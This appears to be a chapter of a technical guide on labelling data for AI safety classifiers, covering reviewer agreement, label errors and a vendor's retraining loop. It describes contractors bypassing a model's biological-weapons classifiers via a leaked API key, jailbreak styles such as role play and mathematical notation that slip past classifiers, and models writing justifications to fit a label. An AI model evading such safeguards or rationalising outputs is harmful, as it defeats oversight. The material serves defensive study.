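Wrong flags fall by more than three quarters. In the example with 5,000 arrivals a day, a 48% cut would leave 2,600 a day, which the existing reviewers could handle with time to spare.

Another company might not see the same saving, because OpenAI measured it against its own earlier system and precision would be lower on a site where abuse is rarer. According to ROOST, OpenAI warns in its documentation that precision on live traffic can differ greatly from precision on a test set.

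A system could also find as many abusive images as the one before it and still miss most of them, because both could miss the same ones. OpenAI published the classifier's recall on test images for several groups of children, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that it was 61.3% for images tagged as showing Black children and between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups. The classifier therefore missed abuse of Black children about 2.5 to 4 times as often. Reviewers can't correct these errors if the images never reach them. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the figures, since other makers of such classifiers have not, and their classifiers may be no better.

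### Measuring agreement between reviewers

Once two people have labelled the same exchanges, the developer can check how often they agree. The simple percentage is misleading when nearly everything is benign. Suppose two reviewers label the same 1,000 exchanges:

| | Second reviewer: harmful | Second reviewer: benign |
|---|---:|---:|
| First reviewer: harmful | 30 | 20 |
| First reviewer: benign | 20 | 930 |

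The labellers agreed on 960 of 1,000 exchanges, or 96%. But they agreed on only 30 of the 70 that at least one of them called harmful.

Cohen's kappa allows for the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each reviewer marked 5% of the exchanges harmful. If they had assigned those labels at random, both would have chosen "harmful" 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time and "benign" 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, so pₑ is 0.905. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means only as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

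Kappa depends on how common harm is in the sample. If the reviewers had agreed on 480 harmful and 480 benign exchanges and still disagreed on 40, their agreement would again be 96%, but kappa would be 0.92. A team's kappa can therefore rise when the queue includes more harmful exchanges, even if no reviewer has improved. Comparing kappa over time is safer on the random part of the queue.

A low kappa can also have different causes. If policy experts disagree with one another, the policy is probably unclear. If the experts agree and new reviewers don't, the reviewers need more training or better instructions.

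### Google's experiment with expert labels

Experts can label only a limited number of cases, so it makes sense to give them the ones that will improve the classifier most. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) tested a way to choose those cases for classifiers of unsafe advertisements at Google. In their experiment, they cut the number of training examples from about 100,000 to under 500.

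A language model with no special training for the task first reads a description of the unwanted content, such as clickbait, and labels a large number of ads. A program then groups similar ads, keeping those labelled clickbait separate from those labelled benign. Where a clickbait group overlaps with a benign group, the model's labels are probably unreliable. The program searches the overlap for pairs of very similar ads with different labels, and experts decide the correct label for each ad. If there are too many pairs, the program prioritises those that represent a larger area of the data.

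Like the uncertainty sampling that OpenAI used for its moderation system, this method finds cases near the boundary. It also covers different areas, so the experts don't have to read every one of the thousands of nearly identical ads that a classifier may be uncertain about.

The experts' labels are split at random into a test set and a set for further training. The retrained model labels the ads again, and the cycle repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or until it stops improving.

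Krause and Chang tried this on an easier and a harder ad-safety task, with two small models, Gemini Nano-1 (1.8 billion parameters) and Nano-2 (3.25 billion). For comparison, they trained the same models on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers for each task. The expert process took six rounds on the easier task, with about 400 training and 250 test examples, and five rounds on the harder one, with about 250 and 150. The table shows the kappa scores:

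| Agreement | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Experts with one another | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Nano-1 trained on crowd labels, with experts | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Nano-1 trained on expert labels, with experts | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Nano-2 trained on crowd labels, with experts | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Nano-2 trained on expert labels, with experts | 0.56 | 0.38 |

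Training Nano-2 on a few hundred expert labels instead of 100,000 crowd labels raised its kappa by 55% to 65%. Nano-1 gained almost nothing, so good labels may not help a model that is too small for the task. Nano-2 still fell well short of the experts. Its kappa of 0.38 on the harder task was just under 0.4, which Krause and Chang describe as generally acceptable.

The first two rows suggest that the harder policy was still clear enough for experts to apply, since their agreement fell only from 0.81 to 0.78. Crowd workers' agreement with the experts fell much further, from 0.59 to 0.41. Krause and Chang found that expert labels need a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowd labels reliably, and their own experts were just below that on the harder task.

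The experiment changed the examples as well as the labellers. About 40% of the expert-labelled examples were positive, compared with about 5% of the crowd-labelled ones, and the experts saw the most confusing cases. Some of Nano-2's improvement may therefore come from the choice and balance of examples rather than from the experts' skill. Having crowd workers label the same few hundred ads would have helped to separate these effects.

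The saving in human work is also smaller than the saving in training examples. The easier task needed about 650 ads, including the test examples. Two experts rated each ad, so they made about 1,300 decisions in total, which is still very few. The "10,000x" in the title refers to larger models that Google uses in production, which the experiment did not include.

A developer would still need some random sampling, as with OpenAI's score-based methods. If the first model confidently labels every ad of some harmful kind as benign, no group of ads labelled clickbait overlaps with them, so the experts never see an example.

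Meta's researchers also got good results from a few well-chosen examples, according to PPC Land. They ran a model several times on each of 677 labelled cases, and it was always right on 540, always wrong on 76 and inconsistent on 61. Reinforcement learning on just the 61 inconsistent cases worked about as well as ordinary training on the full dataset. Removing the 76 cases the model always got wrong also improved the results. In a labelling queue, such cases deserve a second review before anyone discards them, because either the model is misapplying the policy or the original reviewer made a mistake.

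### What the work asks of reviewers

Meta trains its reviewers for two months, which suggests how much they have to learn. Its policies have levels of severity, exceptions, and rules that vary by country. A developer who loses an experienced reviewer therefore can't replace that person quickly. The policy team first labels several hundred examples to set the standard. According to PPC Land, expanding that set to several thousand expert labels takes months and costs about ten times as much.

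Reviewers may also spend their days looking at violence or child abuse. Rodriguez and colleagues state that classifiers help protect investigators from the mental health risks of seeing large amounts of traumatic material. This protection depends on how managers use the classifier. In the earlier example, OpenAI's new image classifier spares reviewers 480 harmless images but leaves all 375 abusive ones. Reviewers who finish the shorter queue and then do something else see as much abuse as before, but if managers fill the freed time with more flagged images, each reviewer sees nearly twice as much.

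The queue's software can also reduce reviewers' exposure by blurring an image until the reviewer chooses to see it, grouping copies so that one decision covers them all, and rotating people between disturbing and ordinary cases. OpenAI's developer guide includes recommendations for protecting people who review sensitive material, according to El Observador.

A model's suggested label saves time, but reviewers may accept it too readily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The bias is likely to be strongest when reviewers are tired or rushed, or when the model is usually right. Kappa can't detect it and may even rise, because two reviewers who both accept the model's suggestions will agree with each other.

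A persuasive explanation could make this worse. When Meta's researchers rewarded models only for correct labels, the models' explanations shrank from about 250 words to under 50. PPC Land reports that the models increasingly wrote justifications to fit the label instead of reasoning from the content. A reviewer who finds such an explanation convincing has learned little about whether the label is right.

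A developer can measure deference by hiding the model's suggested label from reviewers on a random half of the cases. Suppose reviewers choose a different label from the model in 12% of cases when they can't see its suggestion and in 5% when they can. In about 7 of every 100 cases, then, seeing the suggestion leads them to accept a label they would otherwise have rejected. For severe or uncertain cases, where an independent decision matters most, the developer could have reviewers decide before they see the model's label, although this takes longer.

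### Contractors without filters

Reviewers and other contractors need access to the models they help to train, and that access can be dangerous. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026 (see also ai.rud.is' commentary on Anthropic's report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges.

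The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off blocking and stopped the system from recording flags or sending them for review. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than just rate a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out someone who wanted to build a biological weapon.

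Anthropic had no flags to search, so it relied on Claude Sonnet 5's reading of the transcripts, described earlier. Excluding transcripts from Anthropic's own teams, the model marked 440 as high risk, of which 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Reading all 62 was sensible, but the red-teaming transcripts may have deserved more attention. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concedes in a footnote to its report that a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's dangerous questions would have looked like part of the job. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378, then even with nothing concerning found in them, the whole group could, at 95% confidence, contain as many as 34 concerning transcripts. Staff could have read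 all 378 in a few days.

Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But the discovery led the company to consider similar undiscovered problems more likely, and to raise its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

Some labelling work requires harmful answers, so a developer can't always block them. It can still record every flag, limit most contractors to rating fixed answers, and check the identity of those who need more access. It also has to protect the platform. In a separate incident, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could reach Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without its biological classifiers.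 Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes, but the route had been open for several weeks.

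## Wrong labels and what they do to a classifier

Some labels from the queue are wrong, and so are some on synthetic examples. The damage depends a lot on where the errors fall. Thousands of mistakes scattered at random across a large training set may do little harm, while a hundred mistakes on one kind of question can teach the classifier to block it.

### Where wrong labels come from

Reviewers in a hurry sometimes pick the wrong label. These mistakes are close to random, so they affect every kind of exchange about equally.

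Other errors are more common in one class than in another. Reviewers who fear missing something dangerous tend to label doubtful cases harmful. Refusals stored with the label "harmful", as described earlier, cause a similar problem in synthetic data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open classifier that Astroware AI trained mainly on synthetic prompts in 46 languages, lists these mislabeled refusals among the errors that trigger no warning. The developers discovered the problem when a Swahili refusal passed a filter that looked for English phrases.

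Errors also concentrate on hard cases. The clearest evidence comes from outside safety. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed all 400,000 scanned pages in a standard test of document classification. About 10.5% had wrong labels, ranging from 1.5% of résumés to 31.3% of letters. The dataset's creators had never published definitions of its categories.

Some disagreement comes from an unclear policy, as with the pesticide question. Adding reviewers can't settle it, because the policy doesn't yet define a correct answer.

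A model that labels data can make any of these errors, but it tends to repeat them, and may misread the same rule thousands of times. HaloGuard's developers used a model to check that translations of harmful prompts had kept their harmful intent. In a trial with Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review and another check had found accurate. Using it on all the Amharic data would have removed almost all the harmful examples and left the harmless ones, so the developers turned it off for Amharic and several other African languages.

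Developers sometimes rely on a single model for every label. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a training set labelled entirely by Meta's Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 was the best of the candidate models, yet its F1 averaged over categories was 0.517 and it flagged 6.8% of benign test cases. At that rate, it would label about 670 of 9,900 benign exchanges as harmful. The developers used it to label only the training data, so the classifier's test scores don't just measure agreement with Llama Guard 3.

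### The arithmetic of a rare class

Suppose that labellers mark a harmful exchange benign with probability a, and a benign exchange harmful with probability b. If η is the true chance of harm, the chance of a harmful label is

(1 − a)η + b(1 − η).

Take 10,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, with a at 10% and b at 1%:

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled benign | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
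| Benign | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Almost 99% of the labels are right, but 99 of the 189 exchanges labeled harmful are harmless. A perfect classifier would flag the 100 harmful exchanges, only 90 of which are labeled harmful. Testing it against these labels would give a recall of 90 out of 189, or 48%.

Most of the problem comes from b. Cutting a to zero would still leave 99 wrong harmful labels, but cutting b to 0.1% would leave about 10.

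The formula also works for a single exchange, and rearranging it as b + (1 − a − b)η shows why random errors can do little damage. As long as a and b add up to less than 1, an exchange that is more likely to be harmful is also more likely to be labeled harmful. A classifier that learned these labels perfectly would score every harmful exchange 0.90 and every benign one 0.01. These scores are inaccurate but still rank the exchanges correctly, so a developer who sets the threshold by the share of ordinary traffic it flags would flag the same exchanges as with correct labels. However, learning that ranking takes more examples when the labels are noisy.

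This no longer holds when the errors cluster. Suppose all 99 benign exchanges with harmful labels are questions about pesticide safety, and the set contains 110 such questions. Each one has a 90% chance of a harmful label, the same as a truly harmful exchange. The classifier will learn to flag these questions, and no threshold can separate them from truly harmful exchanges.

### Measured effects on classifiers

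Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tested random errors directly by flipping labels in a training set of 127,465 conversations. The table gives the average F1 of two small classifiers, out of 100, on public safety benchmarks:

| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LeanGuard, 395 million parameters | 83.0 | 82.2 | 81.5 | 80.6 |
| T5, 220 million parameters | 80.0 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 75.4 |

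LeanGuard lost less than one point for every 10% of labels flipped. The formula helps explain this. When a and b are equal, an exchange with a 50% chance of harm still has a 50% chance of a harmful label, so even the default threshold remains correct.

A developer shouldn't conclude that 10% of labels can safely be wrong. In the 10,000-exchange example, flipping 10% of labels would mark 990 harmless exchanges as harmful and leave only 90 harmful ones correctly labeled. Na also didn't test errors that cluster on one topic or class, the kind reviewers and models are likely to make.

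Errors in unchecked synthetic data seem much worse, judging by how far accuracy fell when Mazza and Levi skipped the checking. One model wrote all their examples, which were difficult cases, so the mistakes probably followed a pattern. Random errors also have less chance to cancel out in a set of only 1,000 examples. In over 30% of the 1,350 label debates that Mazza and Levi examined, the judges did not simply agree from the start. They suggest that having one model criticise its own examples failed because, without opposition, the model reinforced its first judgment.

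*Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) used the variation in GPT-4's repeated answers to identify doubtful labels. Dropping every example on which the answers varied lowered the trained classifiers' F1 by 0.004. This is limited reassurance for people who label data with a model, because the filter removes only the labels GPT-4 was unsure of and keeps any mistake it makes every time. Filtering also shrank the training set from 1,250 examples to just over 1,000.

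### Audits of safety datasets

HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which their classifier disagreed with the labels of English safety benchmarks. They judged the benchmark wrong in 731 cases (51.5%) and the classifier wrong in 648 (45.6%), and left 41 undecided. They judged that 77% of the classifier's apparent misses were benign prompts mislabelled as harmful, including "Write a plan for world domination", but that only 3% of its apparent false alarms were labelling errors. With the corrected labels, the smaller classifier's miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%.

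That improvement is probably overstated. The developers judged the cases by their own policy, which may be more permissive than the benchmarks' policies. They also reviewed only the cases where the classifier and the benchmark disagreed, so they missed any mistakes the two shared. Correcting those mistakes would have made the classifier's score worse.

In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) looked for the opposite error, harm that the original labels had missed. Their system has language models debate each case using a written policy, and they changed a label only when three human auditors agreed. They flipped 14.67% of the labels they audited in BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers, and 14.44% in ToxicChat, which is also one of HaloGuard's seven benchmarks. The two audits don't necessarily conflict, because a dataset can contain both kinds of error and each team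 was much more likely to find the kind it looked for.

In *Protect* (2025), a teacher model changed about 21% of a dataset's original safety labels, mostly from fail to pass. Some of these changes may be wrong, so 21% is only an upper limit on the share of labels it corrected.

Labelers also disagree much more often about the type of harm than about whether there is any. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, had three models from different companies relabel 32,460 items from nine safety datasets. All three agreed on 20,133, and human adjudicators decided the other 12,327 (38%). The models had to agree on which of 15 categories each unsafe item fell under, so the 38% overstates how often they disagreed about whether an item was safe. For *ATBench* (2026), a collection of records of AI agents at work, five reviewers checked every record after automatic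 filtering. They changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict on only 5 records but made 165 corrections to finer labels, such as the source of the risk. Labels that are accurate enough for deciding what to block may therefore not be accurate enough for a system that handles fraud and self-harm differently.

HaloGuard's lopsided result is roughly what the arithmetic predicts. Suppose a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% scores the 10,000 exchanges in the earlier table, and its errors are independent of the labellers':

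| | Real classifier errors | Wrong labels | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Apparent misses | 9 | 98 | 107 |
| Apparent false alarms | 98 | 9 | 107 |

About 92% of the apparent misses are wrong labels, compared with 8% of the apparent false alarms. Training on the 107 misses without review would teach the classifier to flag 98 benign exchanges. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that image benchmarks built from cases models fail on also had a higher share of label errors, and that the share grew as the selection became stricter. The problem gets worse as the classifier improves, because all of a perfect classifier's apparent failures would be label errors.

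### Repeating and checking labels

The simplest remedy is to have three people label each exchange and take the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of a wrong label falls from 10% to 2.8% for harmful exchanges and from 1% to about 0.03% for benign ones. In the example, about 100 exchanges would then be labeled harmful, 3 of them wrongly. This would take 20,000 extra labeling decisions.

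Relabelling only the 189 exchanges labelled harmful takes much less work. Two more opinions on each would take 378 decisions and leave about 91 harmful labels, 2 of them wrong. But this would miss the ten harmful exchanges labelled benign, and it would probably mislabel one more harmful exchange as benign.

Both calculations assume that labelers make errors independently. Three copies of one model don't, and neither do three reviewers who follow the same misleading instruction, even if their kappa is high.

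Markov and colleagues at OpenAI found that auditing random labels was nearly useless for rare harms, because the many easy benign cases kept the agreement rate high. They instead concentrated on cases that were likely to be wrong. For each category, they audited 10 examples that labellers had marked harmful and 10 that the classifier had scored above 50%. They used the auditors' decisions as the correct answers to calculate the labellers' F1 score, which showed which categories needed better training or instructions.

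They also periodically split the training data in two, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. They flagged examples where the model's prediction differed from the label. Auditors checked a random sample of these, and if more than 30% had wrong labels, labellers relabelled all the flagged examples. Below that level, most flagged examples are hard cases with correct labels.

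### Confident learning

Confident learning (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2021) extends this kind of cross-check to estimate how many labels are wrong. The developer divides the data into, say, five parts and scores each part with a model trained on the other four, so that no model scores an example it was trained on.

The method then averages the harm scores of all examples labelled harmful. If an example labelled benign scores above that average, the method counts it as probably harmful. Likewise, it counts an example labelled harmful as probably benign if it scores below the average for examples labelled benign. The counts give an estimate of how often each kind of error occurs, and a reviewer checks the flagged examples.

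In the 10,000-exchange example with scattered errors, an ideal model would score harmful exchanges 0.90 and benign ones 0.01. The average score over the 189 exchanges labeled harmful would be about 0.43. The ten harmful exchanges labeled benign would score 0.90, well above that average, so the method would find them. With the clustered pesticide errors, the model would score all 110 questions about 0.90. The method would miss the 99 wrong labels and might report the 11 correct ones as mistakes.

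Confident learning has had mixed results on real data. In most of the image tests in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), its estimates were 70% to 101% of the true error rate, and 92% to 97% of the labels it flagged were wrong. With one set of labels from human annotators, it estimated an error rate of 34.7% when the true rate was 41.3%. In another test, about a quarter of the labels it flagged were correct. It did much worse on the scanned documents. Human review found 11.8% of those labels wrong, but Larson and Leach report that confident learning estimated 2% to 6% and found fewer than a quarter of the errors.

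Duplicates may be part of the reason. About 35% of the test documents had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, and a model trained on one copy with a wrong label will tend to give the other copy the same label. Paraphrased and translated versions of a synthetic example create the same risk if some are in the training set and others are in the test set.

The method also relies on scores that behave like probabilities, and *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) reports that calibrating the scores helps it find wrong labels. Even a calibrated score that contradicts a label could mean that the example is hard rather than mislabeled. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) tried to tell the two apart by running a safety classifier four times on each training prompt. The classifier got 85% of the prompts right in all four runs. Prompts that it got right two or three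 times counted as hard, and adding them to the training data improved performance by 0.5%. As with Meta's cases, examples that a model never gets right need a second review.

### Training with labels that may be wrong

A developer can also keep the labels as they are and change the training loss. One approach uses the earlier formula to convert the classifier's score p into the chance of a harmful label, (1 − a)p + b(1 − p), and compares that with the actual label. If a is 10%, a score near 1 on a harmful exchange becomes about a 90% chance of a harmful label, so an occasional benign label adds little to the loss.

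This works if a and b are the same for every exchange in a class and the developer knows them accurately. As with Pinterest's correction for prevalence, a small mistake in b can badly distort the result when harm is rare. The method would also fail if errors clustered on pesticide questions, even if the average rates were exactly right.

Some losses need no estimate of a or b. Na tried generalised cross-entropy, which limits the penalty when the classifier strongly contradicts a label, and label smoothing, which replaces 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme targets. Average F1 was 81.8 with generalised cross-entropy and 82.9 with label smoothing, the same as with ordinary training. These runs used the original labels without added errors, so the methods might still help with noisier data.

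Soft labels replace a yes-or-no label with a probability. If three of four reviewers call an exchange harmful, its soft label is 0.75, and the training penalty is

−0.75 log p − 0.25 log(1 − p),

which is smallest when the classifier's score p is also 0.75. A larger classifier can supply the probabilities too. Soft labels keep the classifier from becoming certain about doubtful cases, but they only help if the source knows when it is unsure. If a model is 99% sure of a wrong answer, its soft label is almost as harmful as a hard one.

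Cunningham and colleagues trained a Claude Sonnet 4 probe on either hard labels from the synthetic pipeline or soft labels from a much larger classifier, a fine-tuned version of Sonnet 4. The resulting probes performed similarly, so for that probe and training data, the developer could skip scoring every example with the larger classifier.

The result provides little evidence about how well probes tolerate wrong labels. The researchers added no errors and gave no figures for the comparison. The pipeline's labels may have had few errors to correct. The larger classifier was also a Constitutional Classifier, so it had probably learned from similar synthetic labels and could have passed on their mistakes. A simple probe may also be unable to use the extra detail in a soft label. Testing tolerance would require adding known errors, both random and clustered, and comparing the probes on expert-checked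 labels.

### Disagreement worth keeping

Some researchers object to treating all disagreement as error. Markov and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about hate speech. If only one reviewer in five recognises a coded insult, a majority vote labels it "benign" and discards the only informed opinion. A soft label of 0.2 records that reviewer's vote, but doesn't indicate whether the reviewer was better informed or careless.

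A blocking system has to make one decision even when labelers disagree, because the user either gets the answer or doesn't. Training on split votes produces middling scores, so the threshold determines whether the answer is blocked, possibly without anyone having discussed the disagreement.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a compromise from Alibaba's Qwen team, a third label called "controversial". The team split its training data in half and trained two kinds of model on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, so that one kind was more permissive. These models then labelled the other half, and examples on which they conflicted became controversial. Whoever uses the finished classifier chooses a strict mode, which treats controversial cases as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats them as safe. The F1 scores of the largest version depend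 heavily on this choice:

| Benchmark of user prompts | Strict | Loose |
|---|---:|---:|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |

The classifier is the same in both columns, so the differences of 12 to 15 points come from how it treats controversial cases. Much of the apparent error on these benchmarks may therefore be a difference in policy. The headline average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each benchmark, but a company has to choose a mode without knowing which will suit its traffic. The "controversial" label also marks cases where the models' answers change with the mix of training data, and these aren't necessarily the cases people disagree about.

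A developer can store every reviewer's decision and reason, then derive a single training label from them under the current policy. This keeps a record of the disagreement without passing it on to the user. If the policy on pesticides changes, the developer can use the stored reasons to find which old labels to reconsider, without having reviewers reread the whole dataset.

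## A retraining round from discovered failure to new version

Once a developer has reliable labels for a new kind of failure, it has to train a classifier that handles that failure without getting worse at what the old one did well. Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company that supplies a safety classifier to other businesses, has published an unusually full account of this process. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), the system that has retrained Sangfor's classifier since April 2026, and covers six rounds of retraining.

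The classifier is small, with 1.7 billion parameters. Sangfor trained the first version on about 200,000 Chinese and English records and deployed it on March 30, 2026. It labels each exchange harmful or benign, names a category and gives a short justification.

### What starts a round

A round starts when Sangfor's security staff confirm that the deployed classifier is failing in a new way. The failure may come from a new style of attack, which puts a familiar harmful request into an unfamiliar form. It may also involve a new category of harm, where the wording is ordinary but the classifier never learned that the content breaks the policy.

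Staff learn of new attacks from customers, their own red-team exercises, research papers and security forums. For each one, they write a description of what counts as harmful and what doesn't, and attach at least 30 examples. For gambling, for example, text is harmful if it coaches or encourages people to bet, but not if it discusses regulation or warns against betting.

New categories are harder to notice because nothing about them looks like an attack. Customers report most of them, such as a bank that saw the classifier let through requests for gambling help. To find categories that nobody has reported, Sangfor gives each exchange a novelty score. A program converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and finds the 10 nearest examples in the training set. The score is

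s(x) = (1/10) Σ (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))), summed over those 10 examples x′.

Here φ is the embedding, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. An exchange with an average similarity of 0.9 to its neighbours scores 0.1, and one with an average of 0.6 scores 0.4.

Sangfor sets the cut-off by scoring each training example against the others and taking the value that 99% of the scores fall below. About 1% of exchanges, or 10,000 in a million, would therefore exceed it even if nothing in the traffic were new. The program groups similar exchanges and sends staff only groups of at least 30, so they don't have to review every one. Staff then decide whether a group is a new harm, a harmless change in what people ask about, or noise. Once the classifier has trained on a new category, those examples become neighbours, so similar exchanges stop scoring as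 novel.

The score measures distance from the training data, so it can miss a new harm on a familiar topic. One of Sangfor's six threats was dangerous safety advice, such as telling people to switch on a fan during a gas leak. An embedding could easily place this close to good advice about gas leaks. Ming and colleagues don't say how many threats were discovered using the score, so it is unclear how much the score adds to customers' reports.

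The system could start a round automatically, but Sangfor requires human confirmation. Otherwise, an attacker could try to corrupt the classifier by sending it misleading traffic.

### From 30 examples to 4,000

A language model turns the examples of a new attack into rewriting rules and applies them to plain requests from a pool of over 50,000 harmful and 50,000 benign ones. Each rewritten request keeps its original label. The pool covers ten categories of harm, so the classifier trains on the new form across all ten, not only on the topics in the first 30 examples. Most of the benign requests are ordinary, but 20% to 30% are near the boundary with harmful ones.

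For a new category, the model writes requests in the style of the examples, and all the benign ones are close to the boundary with harmful ones. For example, a harmful question about which betting system is more scientific might be paired with a benign one about how banks detect illegal transfers.

Each round produces about 4,000 examples, usually split equally between harmful and benign and between Chinese and English. Sangfor uses three models from different companies to write them, partly for variety and partly because a single model refuses some of the requests.

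Another step checks each label against instructions based on the staff's description. Examples labelled harmful and benign have separate instructions because the labelling errors tend to differ. For instance, an anti-gambling warning may be wrongly labelled harmful, and a betting guide presented as neutral analysis may be wrongly labelled benign. The system also checks that a new attack appears in all ten categories. It sends failures back for repair instead of discarding the whole batch.

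Staff spend about two hours confirming a threat and preparing this material. The work is worth doing carefully because the generator and the checker use the same description, so a mistake in it would probably pass the check and affect thousands of labels.

### Training on the classifier's own mistakes

Before training, SESG has the deployed classifier label every new example eight times, with some randomness in its answers. An example counts as hard if the classifier gets it wrong even once or if its average confidence is 80% or less. Sangfor keeps all the hard examples but only some of the easy ones. It keeps half as many easy examples as hard ones for the label the classifier handles better, and a quarter as many for the other label.

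On role-play requests, the original classifier flagged 67% of the benign test cases, so most of the hard examples were benign. The published totals and the formula imply roughly this training set:

| Role-play examples | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hard, all kept | 570 | 1,104 | 1,674 |
| Easy, some kept | 285 | 276 | 561 |
| Total | 855 | 1,380 | 2,235 |

The hard examples are 66% benign, and a classifier trained only on them could approve too much role play. Adding the easy ones lowers that share to 62%. If Sangfor had reversed the two rates, the benign share would have risen to 70%.

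Ming and colleagues tested these choices on two of the six threats. The table gives the number of new training examples and the resulting F1, out of 100:

| Examples kept | Gambling: number | Gambling: F1 | Role play: number | Role play: F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 4,000 | 97.3 | 4,000 | 98.5 |
| Hard only | 2,080 | 90.1 | 1,674 | 93.6 |
| Hard and easy, rates reversed | 2,980 | 94.0 | 2,368 | 97.3 |
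| Hard and easy, Sangfor's rates | 2,740 | 98.6 | 2,235 | 98.4 |

The 93.6 is a correction of the paper's printed figure of 89.4, which is also the recall in that row. The recall and false-positive rate together give 93.6.

The main benefit is a smaller training set. Compared with keeping everything, Sangfor's method made about 9 fewer errors on 756 gambling test cases and did no better on role play. Reversing the rates does more damage, giving a false-positive rate on gambling of 8.0% instead of 1.5%.

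Like any selection based on a classifier's mistakes, the method also concentrates label errors. If 80 of the 4,000 labels (2%) are wrong and the classifier disagrees with all 80, they all stay in the set of 2,235 and make up 3.6% of it. Checking labels before this step therefore matters more than it would if Sangfor kept the whole batch.

### Deploy, repair or regenerate

Sangfor trains a new classifier and tests it on the new threat and on all the earlier ones. An automatic rule then decides what happens next:

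- If F1 on the new threat is below 90, the system generates new data.
- If F1 is at least 95 and no earlier threat has lost more than 5 points, the system deploys the classifier.
- In all other cases, the system tries to repair the classifier with reinforcement learning and tests it again.

If regeneration fails a second time, staff take over. In the repair stage, the classifier labels each example eight times. Training rewards correct labels, penalises missed harm more than wrong flags, and gives more weight to examples the classifier keeps getting wrong.

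Two of the six rounds needed this repair. In the role-play round, it raised F1 on the new threat from 93.5 to 98.4 and improved the scores on all four earlier threats. But the score on a mathematical style of attack, which the classifier had not yet been trained on, fell from 73.2 to 68.7. The rule didn't cover that attack because Sangfor had not yet added it to the set of known threats.

The rule compares each candidate only with the version before it, so permitted losses can add up. A threat that scored 95 after the first round could fall to 70 after five more without breaking the limit. Comparing each score with the best from any earlier version would prevent this. The rule also doesn't cover general test sets, which Sangfor only monitors. In the gambling round, F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set fell from 77.8 to 73.8, then recovered to 77.0 one round later.

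### Results of the six rounds

In practice, Sangfor's losses on earlier threats were small. The table shows F1 on its test sets, including results for AdaptiveGuard, a competing method that Sangfor's researchers ran for comparison:

| Threat, in order of training | Original version | After its own round | After all six rounds | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 93.6 |
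| False territorial claims | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 18.8 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 70.1 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 86.4 |
| Role play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 92.5 |

The largest improvement, from 21.56 to 98.98, was on false claims about which country a place belongs to. One question about hot pot, for example, assumes Chongqing is in South Korea. The original classifier had not learned any rule against such claims, so its low score mostly reflects a gap in its policy. Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 0.88 on the same test, probably because its policy doesn't prohibit such claims either. The mathematical attack is a better test of detection because it disguises requests that the original policy already prohibited.

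Sangfor built these six test sets largely from cases that its deployed classifier had misclassified, so the earlier versions score worse on them than they would on a random sample. The set for dangerous safety advice is also small, with 128 harmful and 56 benign cases.

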